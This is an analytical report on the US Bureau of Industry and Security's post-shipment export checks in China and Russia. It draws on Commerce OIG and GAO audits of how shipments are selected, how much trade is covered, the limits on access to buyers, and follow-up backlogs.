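For its May 2026 report, the Commerce Department OIG interviewed all eight specialists who had selected the Russia-related checks, as well as their supervisors. It also reviewed 157 of the 676 checks identified in IMS-R as mainly concerning Russia or Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The auditors included all 38 unfavorable checks and all 94 unverified checks, but used their judgment to select 25 of the 544 favorable ones, so percentages from this group do not describe the full 676. This limits the findings on missing documents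 more than those on selection, which come mainly from the interviews.

| | March 2020 report | May 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Checks covered | Fiscal 2015–2017 | Fiscal 2022–2023 |
| Specialists interviewed | 6 of 7 | 8 of 8 |
| How far back specialists searched | 1 month to 3 years | 12 months to 5 years |
| Written procedure for selecting checks | None | None |
| Supervisors' review | Did not generally check the recorded reasons for accuracy | Checked data for accuracy, but did not mention checking the choice against BIS's priorities |

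The OIG concluded that most specialists did not know about or use the targeting guidelines, but its description of the interviews is less conclusive. One specialist was not familiar with the guidelines, and the majority "did not indicate" whether they used them. Those specialists may have followed the guidelines without mentioning it, and the OIG did not report whether the auditors had asked each specialist directly.

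The guidelines did not say how far back to search for shipments, so one specialist looked at shipments that were 12 months old and another at shipments up to five years old. An officer who visits soon after delivery is more likely to find the item in place, while searching further back can reveal a pattern in what a company buys. But the government generally has five years to bring a case, so a violation found in a five-year-old shipment may be too old to punish.

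None of the eight specialists had done a risk assessment, which would have compared the goods, buyers and routes in their region to find where diversion was most likely. They also kept no records of the analysis behind their choices. The lack of records is probably the most serious finding on selection. Experienced specialists may choose well without a fixed method, but supervisors and auditors can't tell whether they did unless the reasons are recorded.

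### Searching by hand

Specialists searched millions of shipping records with manual queries and spreadsheets. A senior BIS official compared this to "finding a needle in a haystack". BIS had designed IMS-R to track investigations, and the system could not combine data from several sources or suggest shipments to check. It also could not import shipping records, so specialists had to copy in the details by hand. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to search certain systems and worked from spreadsheets that colleagues had prepared.

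Specialists learned of new export controls, including the October 2022 rule on advanced chips, by email. Each specialist then had to work out how to change their own searches. If a specialist overlooked a new classification number, the system would not have flagged the shipments their search missed.

In its 2026 audit, the Commerce Department OIG considered it "reasonable to assume" that high-risk items were going unmonitored. That assumption is reasonable, but this time the OIG did not report running its own searches for shipments the specialists had missed. The audit is therefore good evidence of a weak process, but it does not show how many dangerous shipments BIS overlooked as a result.

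### How much of the trade with China BIS checks

In its June 2026 audit, the Commerce Department OIG measured coverage by dividing the number of post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong by the number of exports.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment verifications | Share of exports | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 0.0054% | 1 in 18,600 |
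| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 0.0041% | 1 in 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 0.0031% | 1 in 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 0.0125% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 0.0097% | 1 in 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 0.0069% | 1 in 14,600 |

Coverage was less than a hundredth of 1 percent, so the OIG's description of it as "less than 1 percent" is true but makes it sound much higher than it was. Coverage was also slightly lower than the table suggests, because the 642 are verifications that BIS approved, and the OIG found that officers had never carried out 23 of them.

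The number of verifications nearly quadrupled in fiscal 2023, but the OIG did not explain why. Russia-related checks rose from 174 to 502 that year, and at least one concerned a company that claimed to be in Hong Kong. BIS may therefore have made some of the extra visits to find goods on their way to Russia rather than to monitor China's own use of American technology.

### A more informative measure

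BIS had already objected to this kind of comparison in March 2026, in its reply to a draft of the Russia audit. The Commerce Department OIG had written that BIS checked less than 1 percent of all items exported each year. BIS answered that the vast majority of American exports are outside its jurisdiction, and that many others, such as farm products, do not pose enough risk to justify a visit. The OIG replied that BIS still needed a better process for finding high-risk shipments. It kept the figure in the May report and used a similar one for China in June.

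BIS overstated the point about jurisdiction. The EAR apply to most goods in the United States, including ordinary commercial products, except those that another agency controls exclusively.

BIS is right that the ratio is a poor measure. BIS has no reason to visit a Chinese feed mill to check that it is using American soybeans as declared. If soybean exports doubled, the OIG's coverage rate would fall even if BIS monitored chips exactly as before. The OIG's reply is a good argument for choosing shipments more carefully, but it does not justify counting every export in the ratio.

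The share of risky trade that BIS could have checked depends on how many shipments carried a serious risk. If 10,000 of the 9.3 million shipments had carried one, and BIS had aimed every verification at one of them, it would have covered about 6 percent of the risky trade. If a million had, it would have covered 0.06 percent.

A useful ratio would compare verifications with the exports most likely to matter: those under a BIS license, those under a license exception, and unlicensed exports of items on the Commerce Control List. BIS should also calculate it separately for each type of item, since frequent checks on machine tools would not make up for a lack of checks on chips. BIS could do this with the filings it has, because exporters already enter the classification number and the type of authorization.

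BIS approved 17,801 license applications for China in fiscal 2018 to 2022, or about 28 for each of the 642 verifications in fiscal 2020 to 2024. This ratio gives a very rough sense of scale, not a coverage rate, because the periods differ, one license can cover many shipments, and some verifications concern unlicensed goods. It suggests that BIS's coverage of sensitive trade is much higher than 1 in 14,600, though still low.

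For AI chips, counting chips would be better than counting shipments, since a single shipment can contain many chips. The count should also include some chips exported to other countries, because a chip smuggled to China through Malaysia appears in American records as an export to Malaysia and would not be in the OIG's table. In its November 2026 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described Malaysia and four other countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

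### What a 20 percent hit rate means

BIS also defended its checks by pointing to their results. It wrote that almost 20 percent of the Russia-related checks were "non-favorable", and that this demonstrated their effectiveness. The arithmetic is correct, since 132 of the 676 checks were either unfavorable or unverified:

| Rating | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
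| Favorable | 143 | 401 | 544 | 80.5% |
| Unfavorable | 2 | 36 | 38 | 5.6% |
| Unverified | 29 | 65 | 94 | 13.9% |
| Total | 174 | 502 | 676 | 100% |

The OIG misreported this claim in its summary, which says BIS reported "unfavorable outcomes" for nearly 20 percent of the checks. BIS had explained in its letter that this figure included unverified checks. Only 38 checks were unfavorable, and another 94 were unverified. Some of the unverified checks may have involved fronts for Russian buyers, but in others the company may have moved or refused to cooperate.

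Even 38 unfavorable checks are a real result, but they do not show how much diversion BIS failed to find.

Suppose exporters send 100,000 sensitive shipments and buyers divert 1,000 of them, or 1 percent. Specialists pick 500 shipments that look suspicious, and officers find that buyers diverted 100 of those, a hit rate of 20 percent. Applying that rate to all the shipments would give an estimate of 20,000 diversions, which is 20 times the actual number. The checks would also have missed 900 diversions.

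If buyers had diverted 5,000 shipments instead, the same 500 checks could still have found 100 of them. The hit rate would again be 20 percent, but BIS would have missed 4,900 diverted shipments. A high rate can mean that specialists choose well, that diversion is common, or both. A low rate could likewise reflect honest buyers or poor targeting.

BIS could tell these explanations apart by checking some shipments chosen at random from a defined group, such as licensed exports to China. If officers found problems in 2 percent of the random checks and 20 percent of the targeted ones, BIS would know that the shipments its specialists chose were about ten times as likely to have detectable problems as those chosen at random. The random checks would also give BIS an estimate of how common detectable problems were in the whole group.

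Random checks would take up many of the verifications BIS can do each year. If BIS checked 100 random shipments and found no problems, it could say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate of problems was below about 3 percent. But those 100 checks would have used more than half of the 174 verifications for China in fiscal 2024, many of them probably on buyers that nobody suspected. Spreading the random checks over several years would be more realistic. Neither BIS nor the OIG has proposed this. The OIG also did not publish a breakdown of ratings for the 642 China verifications, so there is no published rate of problems even for targeted checks in China.

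### Officers abroad

BIS told the OIG that the number of checks also depends on its staffing. From fiscal 2013 to 2017, BIS completed between 985 and 1,089 checks a year worldwide, while the number of license applications it processed rose by 38 percent. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations abroad. Pairs of special agents from the United States visited countries that the officers did not cover.

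The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) lists 12 officers in ten cities, including Beijing and Hong Kong, and calls this "far too few". BIS had completed more than 1,440 checks in 60 countries in the previous fiscal year, or about 120 per officer if the officers did them all. BIS asked for money to send another 18 officers abroad.

BIS received $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, after requesting $303 million. The OIG reported that Congress had provided some money specifically for hiring export control officers. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 for enough money to increase the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* identifies these officials as export control officers.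 It is unclear whether all 25 were already at their posts.

More officers would help, but BIS would still have to choose which shipments to check. If verifications in China and Hong Kong had grown in proportion to an increase from 12 officers to 65, BIS would have made about 940 in fiscal 2024, or only about 1 for every 1,900 exports. The actual increase could be smaller, since BIS also depends on access to the buyers.

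The fiscal 2027 request includes 57 more analysts for the Office of Enforcement Analysis, where the specialists work. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* describes these as positions for generating enforcement leads and prosecuting cases, so it is unclear how many would choose shipments to check. If BIS adds officers much faster than it improves selection, some of the new visits will go to buyers that better selection would have ruled out.

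### How many checks are enough

The Commerce Department OIG made six recommendations in May 2026, and BIS agreed with four:

| Recommendation | BIS's response |
|---|---|
| 1. Write policy on how specialists select shipments, what records they keep and what supervisors verify | Agreed |
| 2. Train specialists and supervisors in the new procedures | Agreed |
| 3. Study the cost of replacing manual work with automated tools | Disagreed, because work on such tools was already underway |
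| 4. Set up a systematic selection process with red flags and trend reports | Agreed |
| 5. Make sure supervisors confirm follow-up actions before closing a check | Agreed |
| 6. Assess how many high-risk shipments BIS should check | Disagreed |

The OIG treated the third recommendation as implemented because BIS was already working on automated tools. This was generous, since BIS had written that the work was "pending available funding", and a cost study might have helped it get the money.

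The dispute over the sixth recommendation is more important. BIS argued that the right number of checks depends on the administration's changing priorities and on whether officers can get access to buyers. It also warned that "an arbitrary number" would encourage staff to rush checks to meet a target.

Setting a target for the number of end-use checks creates a risk that officers will choose the easiest ones. An officer who needs ten more visits by September may choose cooperative companies near the embassy over a suspicious one in a distant province. But the OIG had asked for an assessment, which would make the target less arbitrary. It also pointed out that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan, so staff already face this pressure. BIS could reduce that pressure by weighting checks according to risk or by setting separate targets for different types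 of goods.

The assessment would also support BIS's budget requests. Kessler told Congress that enforcement resources were "spread too thin", but he did not explain in his written testimony why BIS needs 65 officials abroad instead of 40 or 100. GAO similarly found in 2025 that BIS could not show how it had calculated its staffing needs.

### What changed after 2020

In its 2020 audit, the Commerce Department OIG recommended that BIS write procedures for selecting and recording checks, make sure that the recorded reasons matched the targeting criteria, and prepare for future failures in the export filing system. BIS generally agreed with all three recommendations and responded with guides for staff. In its 2026 audit, the OIG found that the guides explained how to enter data in IMS-R but gave too little detail to help specialists find high-risk shipments. The guides also did not require specialists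 to record how they chose shipments.

BIS had therefore addressed the part about entering data but not the main problem with selection. The 2020 audit still does not appear in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (OIG) list of unimplemented recommendations as of March 31, 2026, and BIS's June 2025 budget request lists no open recommendations from it. The OIG had apparently accepted the guides as sufficient, but five weeks after the date of its own list it reported that specialists were still choosing shipments without a common method.

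This history is a reason to be cautious about BIS's latest promise to "revise its current documentation". A new manual could satisfy the first recommendation on paper, as the guides apparently did after 2020. The OIG could test whether the manual had worked by taking a random sample of new checks and asking a supervisor to explain, from the records alone, why the specialist had chosen each one.

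## What an inspection in China can establish

A visit to a Chinese buyer can show that an item was at a certain address on a certain day, but it is much weaker evidence of how the buyer uses the item for the rest of the year. BIS also needs the Chinese government's permission to make the visit. Auditors described both limits in four reviews between 2002 and 2008. BIS has since changed its procedures and agreed on new terms with China, but a visit by appointment still has the same basic limits.

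### A chipmaking tool and a rack of servers

Suppose BIS licenses the sale of an etching machine, which cuts circuit patterns into silicon, to a chip plant in Shanghai. A year later, an officer finds the machine on the production floor and matches its serial number to the license records. This proves that the machine reached the plant and was there that day. It is also fairly good evidence that it was there the week before, because moving it would mean disconnecting it from power and gas lines and setting it up again.

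When an officer inspects a rack of servers containing advanced AI chips, matching the serial numbers proves only where the servers were that day. BIS arranges the visit in advance and a few technicians can move a rack quickly, so a company that had lent its servers to a military laboratory could bring them back for the inspection. The officer also has to look inside the servers, since someone could remove the chips and leave the cases in place.

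Unannounced visits would be much harder to prepare for. If the servers were missing 20 percent of the time, inspectors would have a 20 percent chance of discovering this with one visit on a random day and a 67 percent chance with five (1 − 0.8⁵). They might never discover it with five announced visits.

Neither inspection proves much about use between visits, and a one-day visit covers less than a tenth of 1 percent of a typical four-year license. A machine that is etching phone chips during a visit could be etching chips for missiles the next day. A military customer could use the servers over a network without moving them. An officer can ask for production records or usage logs, but the company keeps those records and could leave things out.

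Compliance with license conditions depends on the condition. GAO counted 54 standard conditions in 2004, and officials could also write their own. Some are much easier to inspect than others:

| Condition | What an officer could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the item at the named site | Its presence and serial number | Where it is on other days |
| Do not connect it to a wide-area network | Cables and settings | Whether someone connects it later |
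| Do not make chips with features below a set size | Machine settings and recent production, if the officer has the training | What the plant makes after the visit |
| Do not sell the resulting chips to military customers | The company's customer records | Who the customers resell to |

Commerce checked the third kind of condition in February 2003, when it sent a team of its own and Defense Department engineers to inspect chipmaking tools it had licensed for a company in China. The engineers spent a day learning about the tools and how to tell whether the company was using them as the license required. They then examined the equipment and concluded that the company had complied. An inspection can therefore test a technical condition, but this one took a team of engineers and special training for a single license.

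### Favorable ratings for items nobody saw

The best evidence on how officers carried out inspections comes from a January 2004 GAO report (GAO-04-357), requested by Senator Jon Kyl. GAO reviewed reports on 428 post-shipment verifications from fiscal years 2000 to 2002 in eight "countries of concern", including China, India and Russia. It also surveyed special agents who had carried out verifications in these countries, watched a team at work in Russia, and spoke to 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia.

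Officers rated 82 percent of the 428 checks favorable. In 62 cases, or about 18 percent of the favorable ones, they gave that rating without seeing the item. Sometimes the buyer had used it up or built it into another product. At a Russian company that had imported thermal cameras for demonstrations, all but one of the cameras were out in the field. The agents accepted the company's account and rated the check favorable.

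Officers made 104 of the 428 checks at an importer's office instead of at the company using the item, and rated 57 of those 104 favorable. An importer can show who bought a camera, but usually cannot show what the buyer is doing with it.

License conditions received even less attention. Almost all licenses for countries of concern carried them, but nine of the 25 companies told GAO that U.S. officials had neither asked about the conditions nor tried to verify compliance. Only five companies had a copy of the conditions, and when the auditors asked one Indian company for its copy, an employee gave them the sales contract instead.

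Many of the agents also lacked the knowledge to check compliance with a technical license condition. Of the 26 who answered the survey, more than three-quarters had received no training in electronics, telecommunications or several other fields. Those fields accounted for 89 percent of the checks in countries of concern.

The file review is stronger evidence than the company interviews, because the agents' own reports showed they had not seen the items. The interviews covered only 25 companies, and GAO did not say it chose them at random. GAO also published no separate results for China, so the share of unseen items there could have been higher or lower.

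Commerce objected that GAO had overestimated the role of post-shipment verifications in ensuring that buyers complied with their licenses. GAO replied that Commerce's own guidance from June 2000 called the checks the first line of defense against illegal transfers after export. Commerce can reasonably argue that it has other sources of information, such as intelligence and industry tips. But if an officer gives a favorable rating without seeing the item, a licensing officer who relies on that rating may think BIS knows more than it does.

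Commerce generally agreed with the three recommendations: improve technical training, make sure officers assessed compliance with conditions, and require exporters to give buyers the conditions in writing. By June 2006, GAO considered all three implemented. Commerce had updated its training and told agents to take the license conditions with them. It had also decided to count a visit as successful only if the agent could check compliance with the conditions. The written notice rule came from this audit and still applies.

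These changes addressed the main problems in the written procedures. GAO closed the recommendations on the basis of new manuals, forms and rules, and did not report testing another sample of visits.

### Conditions that nobody monitored

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's March 2006 report, *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for China Need to Be Strengthened* (IPE-17500), was one of the yearly reviews that Congress had ordered. It identified five Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses that required a post-shipment verification, and BIS had carried out none of these checks.

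Another 11 licenses for China required the exporter or buyer to submit technical reports, but BIS had not reviewed them to check compliance. Reviewing regular reports could have helped BIS monitor companies in the months between visits. A company can falsify a report, but an officer can check its specific figures against what is on the factory floor.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the Bureau of Industry and Security was checking goods in Hong Kong that needed no license to go on to mainland China, at the expense of checks on goods that did. Even an excellent inspection of goods that needed no license would have revealed little about illegal diversion to the mainland.

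The OIG made nine recommendations. One was to have licensing officers review the technical reports and enforcement officers monitor conditions that required verification. Another was that BIS consider a broader control on items for military use. BIS had approved two licenses even though every reviewing agency was worried about diversion to military use, because the regulations gave officials no basis for refusing them. In June 2007, BIS began requiring licenses for certain otherwise uncontrolled items if the exporter knew they were for military use in China.

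It is harder to tell whether BIS started doing the verifications its licenses required. From fiscal 2002 to 2007, BIS approved 1,466 licenses for chipmaking equipment and materials to China, and 903 of them required a verification, according to GAO. Commerce did not allow GAO to publish how many verifications BIS had carried out, saying the number could help violators see where BIS was looking. GAO wrote only that such checks "remain limited".

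Commerce had a reasonable case for withholding which items it checked most often, but the total number of checks in the country would have revealed much less. The Commerce Department OIG published yearly totals for China and Hong Kong in June 2026.

### Access before the 2004 understanding

BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, began end-use checks in China after a summit in Beijing in June 1998. The press release *Commerce Department Completes 100th End Use Check in China* (October 2000) called the total, an average of about 43 checks a year, "a milestone achievement".

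GAO's April 2002 report (GAO-02-620) was much less favorable. Senator Fred Thompson had asked about China's progress in making chips and about American controls on chipmaking equipment. The auditors spoke to more than 170 people, analyzed licensing data and visited plants in China. They found that China's most advanced plants were two years or less behind American ones, down from seven to ten years in 1986. From fiscal 1997 to 2000, the United States approved about 65 percent of license applications for chipmaking equipment and 78 percent for materials.

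Many of these licenses limited which chips the buyer could make and who could buy them. But U.S. officials in China had not checked any chipmaking equipment in the previous five years. Commerce's head of export enforcement testified in January 2002 that the Chinese government dictated the schedule. Most of the checks it allowed were on high-performance computers that the United States no longer controlled, and 700 other checks were outstanding. At 43 checks a year, BIS would have needed about 16 years to clear them.

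An inspection can also confirm that a site has a product without establishing who supplied it. At the Institute of Semiconductors in Beijing, GAO auditors saw arsine and phosphine, two chipmaking gases that the United States had refused to let American companies sell to the institute. An official there said the gases came from European and Japanese companies. GAO did not verify this, and Commerce had separately charged a company with illegally exporting chemicals, including these gases, to China.

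GAO's recommendations concerned export policy more than inspections. The agency asked Commerce, Defense and State to study whether China could buy equivalent equipment elsewhere and how the sales affected American security. It also asked them to update the controls, or find alternatives if controls could not work, and to report the results to Congress and industry. The departments disagreed, arguing that their existing analysis was sufficient.

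GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented, though in 2008 it accepted that Commerce had met the intent of the one on foreign suppliers by using information from industry, the public and license reviews.

### The 2004 understanding

In April 2004, Commerce and China's Ministry of Commerce agreed on procedures for end-use visits. According to GAO, the understanding set protocols for post-shipment verifications and increased the number that China would allow. The two sides exchanged letters instead of signing a treaty, and the details of the procedures are classified. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the understanding resolved a long-standing problem and should lead to more American exports.

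Six months later, Kenneth Juster, then the head of BIS, said that teams were making visits on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversion (*China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says*, 2004). This was good evidence that access had improved, but weaker evidence that diversion was rare, since a dishonest company has time to prepare for a scheduled visit.

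Juster also said that BIS could be more flexible about licenses if a country gave it the access it needed. This gives a government a reason to allow visits, but it also gives American officials a reason to play down a poor visit, because admitting that access is inadequate would undermine the case for the exports.

The understanding relies partly on End-User Statements, each of which China's Ministry of Commerce issues for a particular purchase. In *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring a statement for every licensed export to China above $5,000, saying that this would make checks easier. The final rule, published the following June (BIS 2007), set the threshold at $50,000 for most exports. The Commerce Department's *China Country Commercial Guide* gives the same figure and notes that some smaller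 transactions also need a statement.

Exports that do not need a license generally do not need a statement either. BIS can still ask to visit the buyer, but the understanding may give it a weaker basis for the request in these cases. The terms are classified, so outsiders cannot determine whether it does.

The understanding was still in effect in 2023, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee's review of BIS called for renegotiating it or restricting exports further, on the grounds that BIS could not carry out meaningful checks in China. BIS has continued to make visits there, but the number of visits does not show how much the officers were allowed to see.

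Totals that combine checks in mainland China and Hong Kong are also hard to interpret. When GAO compared the two in 2003, Hong Kong allowed checks on any item without notice, while mainland China limited the number of visits. The combined total could therefore rise because of Hong Kong even if access to the mainland had not improved.

### Approving the buyer in advance

The 2007 rule also created the Validated End-User program. BIS and the reviewing agencies vet a buyer once, and American companies can then ship it specified items without individual licenses. All the agencies must agree to approve a buyer, but a majority can remove one. Approvals do not expire.

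In return, the buyer must use the items only for civilian purposes, keep records and accept on-site reviews by U.S. officials. BIS also planned to review each company's records and intelligence about it every six months. These reviews could reveal more than a single inspection because a reviewer could compare several years of purchases with the plant's reported output.

GAO examined the program in September 2008 at the request of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (GAO-08-1095). Its auditors analyzed licensing data, interviewed American and Chinese officials, and visited the three approved companies that could receive chipmaking equipment. They found that BIS had started the program without securing the access it depended on.

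BIS approved the first five companies in October 2007. That month, China's Ministry of Commerce prohibited companies in China from hosting foreign officials for export control investigations without its permission. The approved companies had therefore promised access they could not give on their own. The ministry also asked BIS to approve no more companies until the two governments had agreed on terms for the reviews.

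BIS planned to use the 2004 understanding in the meantime, but that understanding required End-User Statements and the new program did not. In April 2008, BIS asked the approved companies to obtain the statements voluntarily. One company told GAO that some suppliers had kept using ordinary licenses to avoid the extra paperwork. BIS's officer in Beijing did not know of any procedures for the on-site reviews.

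GAO recommended suspending the program in China until BIS had an agreement on visits and general procedures for carrying them out. BIS refused, arguing that the 2004 understanding already covered all export control inspections in China, that procedures for end-use checks existed, and that officials should tailor each review to the company. GAO answered that the procedures for choosing companies were only a draft and that those for end-use checks were designed for individual licenses.

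GAO had the better argument on procedures, since officials can tailor a review and still follow a common minimum standard. But the immediate risk was small. Only one of the three chip companies had received anything by June 2008 under the program, which accounted for about 6 percent of chipmaking equipment exports to China.

The United States and China reached an agreement on the reviews in January 2009, and BIS officials told GAO that they had begun conducting them. GAO closed both recommendations as implemented. This agreement is also classified, so the public cannot tell how much notice BIS must give or which parts of a plant its officers may enter.

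The United States later put SMIC, one of the first approved chip companies, on the Entity List. The listing shows how much the government's view of a buyer can change, which is a risk with approvals that never expire. It does not prove that SMIC misused anything it received under the program.

### Penalties for blocked checks

In October 2022, on the day it announced the first chip rule, BIS adopted a policy for cases in which a foreign government prevents an end-use check. If the government has not allowed the check within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS starts the process of putting the company on the Unverified List. If BIS still cannot complete the check within another 60 days, it starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. The interagency committee has to approve the Entity List listing.

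The policy penalizes a company for its government's actions. An honest Chinese manufacturer could lose access to American parts because an official in Beijing would not approve a visit. BIS has few alternatives, since it cannot penalize the Chinese government directly and, without information, cannot tell an honest company from a dishonest one. Companies that might lose supplies also have a reason to press their government to allow visits.

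In December 2022, BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List after Chinese authorities let it complete checks on them. The timing suggests that the policy helped, although China may have had other reasons to cooperate. The Commerce Department's guide for exporters, which covers rules up to December 2024, still warns that a company may go on either list if BIS cannot carry out a check.

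The deadlines pressure China to allow a visit but do little to help the officer learn more from it. A company can return a rack of servers or prepare records within sixty days. China can also meet the deadline by allowing a short visit in which the officer sees the item but not the logs. If BIS counts that as a completed check, the company stays off both lists, and BIS still knows little about how the company uses the item.

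### The foreign-owned plants after 2025

By 2025, the most important chipmakers in the Validated End-User program were foreign companies with plants in China. The South Korean memory chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix could bring in American equipment without individual licenses. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would revoke their authorizations, and the revocation took effect on December 31. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost similar treatment for its Nanjing plant at the same time. BIS did not abolish the program itself.

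BIS said it intended to grant the licenses these companies needed to keep their existing plants running, but not licenses to expand capacity or upgrade technology. The companies then received annual licenses for 2026. The plants can still receive American equipment, but under terms BIS can reconsider each year rather than an approval with no end date.

The change ended the obligation of buyers in the program to accept on-site reviews, unless BIS wrote a similar requirement into the licenses. But a yearly application gives BIS a current list of equipment, which an officer can compare with what is in the plant.

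Inspections work fairly well for enforcing a ban on expansion, because an extra production line is large and hard to move before a visit. A ban on upgrades is harder to check, because a plant can sometimes make more advanced chips by changing its process on the machines it already has. An officer who counted the machines would not detect that change.

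## Completing checks and acting on the results

After an officer visits a Chinese buyer, BIS must record and rate the result and act on any problem. The Commerce Department OIG tested this work in its June 2026 audit (OIG-26-021-A). BIS approved 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and the auditors found 99 of them, about 15 percent, still open in IMS-R. Officers had never made 23 of these visits, and specialists had not submitted the results of the other 76 for closure on time.

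The OIG concluded that BIS had not taken adequate action to enforce export controls for China and Hong Kong. The evidence of a backlog is strong, but the conclusion is much broader.

### The five-day and ten-day rules

Suppose an officer visits a company in Shenzhen that bought an American signal analyzer, and learns that the company has passed it to a military institute. The officer reports this to the export compliance specialist handling the check. Under a November 2020 BIS guide, the specialist has five days from receiving the report to submit an unfavorable or unverified result to a supervisor, or ten days if the result is favorable. Once this check is rated, the specialist opens an investigative lead and adds the company to the Watch List.

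If the specialist never submits the result, the later steps may not happen. If they don't, the licensing officer will get no Watch List warning the next time an exporter names the company in a license application, even though a BIS colleague has already found the problem.

Both time limits start when the specialist receives the officer's results. The Commerce Department OIG cited no deadline for the visit or for the supervisor's decision. An approved check that nobody carries out can therefore stay open for years without exceeding either limit. The auditors also consulted the BIS manual on conducting the visits, which dates from June 2011.

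### Visits that never happened

The 23 verifications that officers never made covered goods worth $1,750,091. The Commerce Department OIG sorted the goods into ten categories, but BIS had the OIG black out the category names in the public version, leaving only the values and the number of verifications. Two verifications in one category covered goods worth $664,000, while seven in another covered goods worth $117,075.

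The public version therefore does not show whether the goods included advanced chips. The OIG wrote that the items might be of concern for reasons related to national security, weapons of mass destruction, military buyers or investigations. Chips and many other products would fit that description.

The total value limits how many chips could have been involved. If every item had been an AI chip priced at $25,000, the 23 verifications would have covered about 70 chips. That would be few for a large data center, but one missed visit can matter more than the shipment's value suggests, because the same buyer may have received other shipments that BIS never selected for a check.

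The redaction may keep smugglers from learning where BIS looks, but a broad label such as "electronics" would have revealed much less than a product name.

The audit also leaves unclear why the visits did not take place. The OIG recommended that supervisors make sure specialists notify export control officers of approved checks, which suggests that some officers never received the request. The Chinese government also controls access to buyers on the mainland, but the OIG did not discuss whether Chinese authorities had blocked any of the 23.

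The difference matters because, under the October 2022 policy on blocked checks, the 60-day countdown toward the Unverified List starts only when BIS requests a check. If BIS never sends the request, the buyer faces no consequence. If China did refuse the check, BIS should have rated it unverified and added the buyer to the Watch List instead of leaving the record open.

When the auditors told BIS about the 23 verifications, BIS created internal notifications in IMS-R so that the buyers would get extra scrutiny before receiving more American exports. The notifications are a sensible precaution, but they do not establish what happened to the goods already shipped. The OIG did not report that BIS later made any of the visits.

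### Results that waited for years

Half of the other 76 verifications had been open for more than a year:

| Time open in IMS-R | Verifications |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 38 |
| 1–2 years | 30 |
| 2–3 years | 4 |
| 3–4 years | 2 |
| 4–5 years | 2 |

These figures do not show exactly how late the specialists were, because the Commerce Department OIG did not explain whether it counted from BIS's approval of a check or from the officer's report. If it counted from approval and BIS took eight months to arrange a visit, a check that had been open for 11 months would be only about three months late. But even a generous allowance for scheduling would not bring the oldest cases close to a ten-day limit.

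The OIG also wrote that "most" of the 76 verifications had been conducted, which implies that some had not, so more than 23 visits may never have happened. Read literally, "most" means at least 39 of the 76, so the total could be anywhere from 23 to 60. It is probably much closer to 23, since the OIG had put the visits it knew had not happened in a separate group.

A long delay can also use up much of the five years the government generally has to bring a case. If a company diverts an item, an officer discovers it a year later, and the result sits unprocessed for two more years, investigators have only two years left. The Commerce Department OIG wrote in its May 2026 audit that BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case.

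### Missing leads and Watch List entries

Of the 76 late verifications, specialists had not opened an investigative lead for five and had not added the Chinese parties to the Watch List for 13. The five are probably among the 13, which would mean 13 checks lacked follow-up rather than 18, because the Commerce Department OIG reported that BIS later corrected "the 13 unsatisfactory verifications" by adding the parties to the list, opening leads, or both.

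The OIG did not publish how many of the 76 results were unfavorable or unverified, so readers cannot calculate the share that specialists failed to follow up on. The 13 failures would be all of those results if there were only 13, but a third of them if there were 39.

The OIG also did not report whether the delays had done any harm. It wrote that foreign companies "may have continued to receive U.S. exports" without BIS knowing whether they were reliable. The auditors could have tested this by searching for the 13 sets of parties in the licenses BIS approved between the officer's report and the Watch List entry. A match would have shown that a licensing officer had approved a sale without a warning BIS should have provided. If there were no matches, the missing entries would have been a procedural failure with no visible effect on licensing.

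The OIG described assessing all 642 verifications, but it reported shortcomings only in the 99 that were open. It did not publish figures on whether specialists had closed the other 543 on time or followed up on the bad results among them. The OIG had found a few weeks earlier, in its audit of the Russia and Belarus controls, that closing a check does not guarantee follow-up.

### Follow-up on the Russia and Belarus checks

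In its May 2026 audit (OIG-26-019-A), the Commerce Department OIG examined what specialists did after supervisors closed a check. The figures are for Russia and Belarus, so they are not failure rates for China, but they are more complete than those in the China audit because they cover every unfavorable and unverified check in the group.

Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had no investigative lead. BIS officials agreed that specialists should have created leads for all seven, and said they hadn't because of a lack of oversight or because staff had taken other actions instead.

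The delays were worse for the 94 unverified checks. BIS told the auditors that a party should go on the Watch List within days of a check closing. This is how long specialists actually took:

| Addition to the Watch List | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 4 | 22 | 26 |
| 60–180 days after closure | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 180–365 days after closure | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More than 365 days after closure | 18 | 5 | 23 |
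| Not added | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 29 | 65 | 94 |

The longest delay was 706 days. In 38 of the 94 cases, or 40 percent, specialists took more than a year to add the party to the list or did not add it at all. They made 19 of the additions only after the auditors asked BIS to confirm that the parties were on the list.

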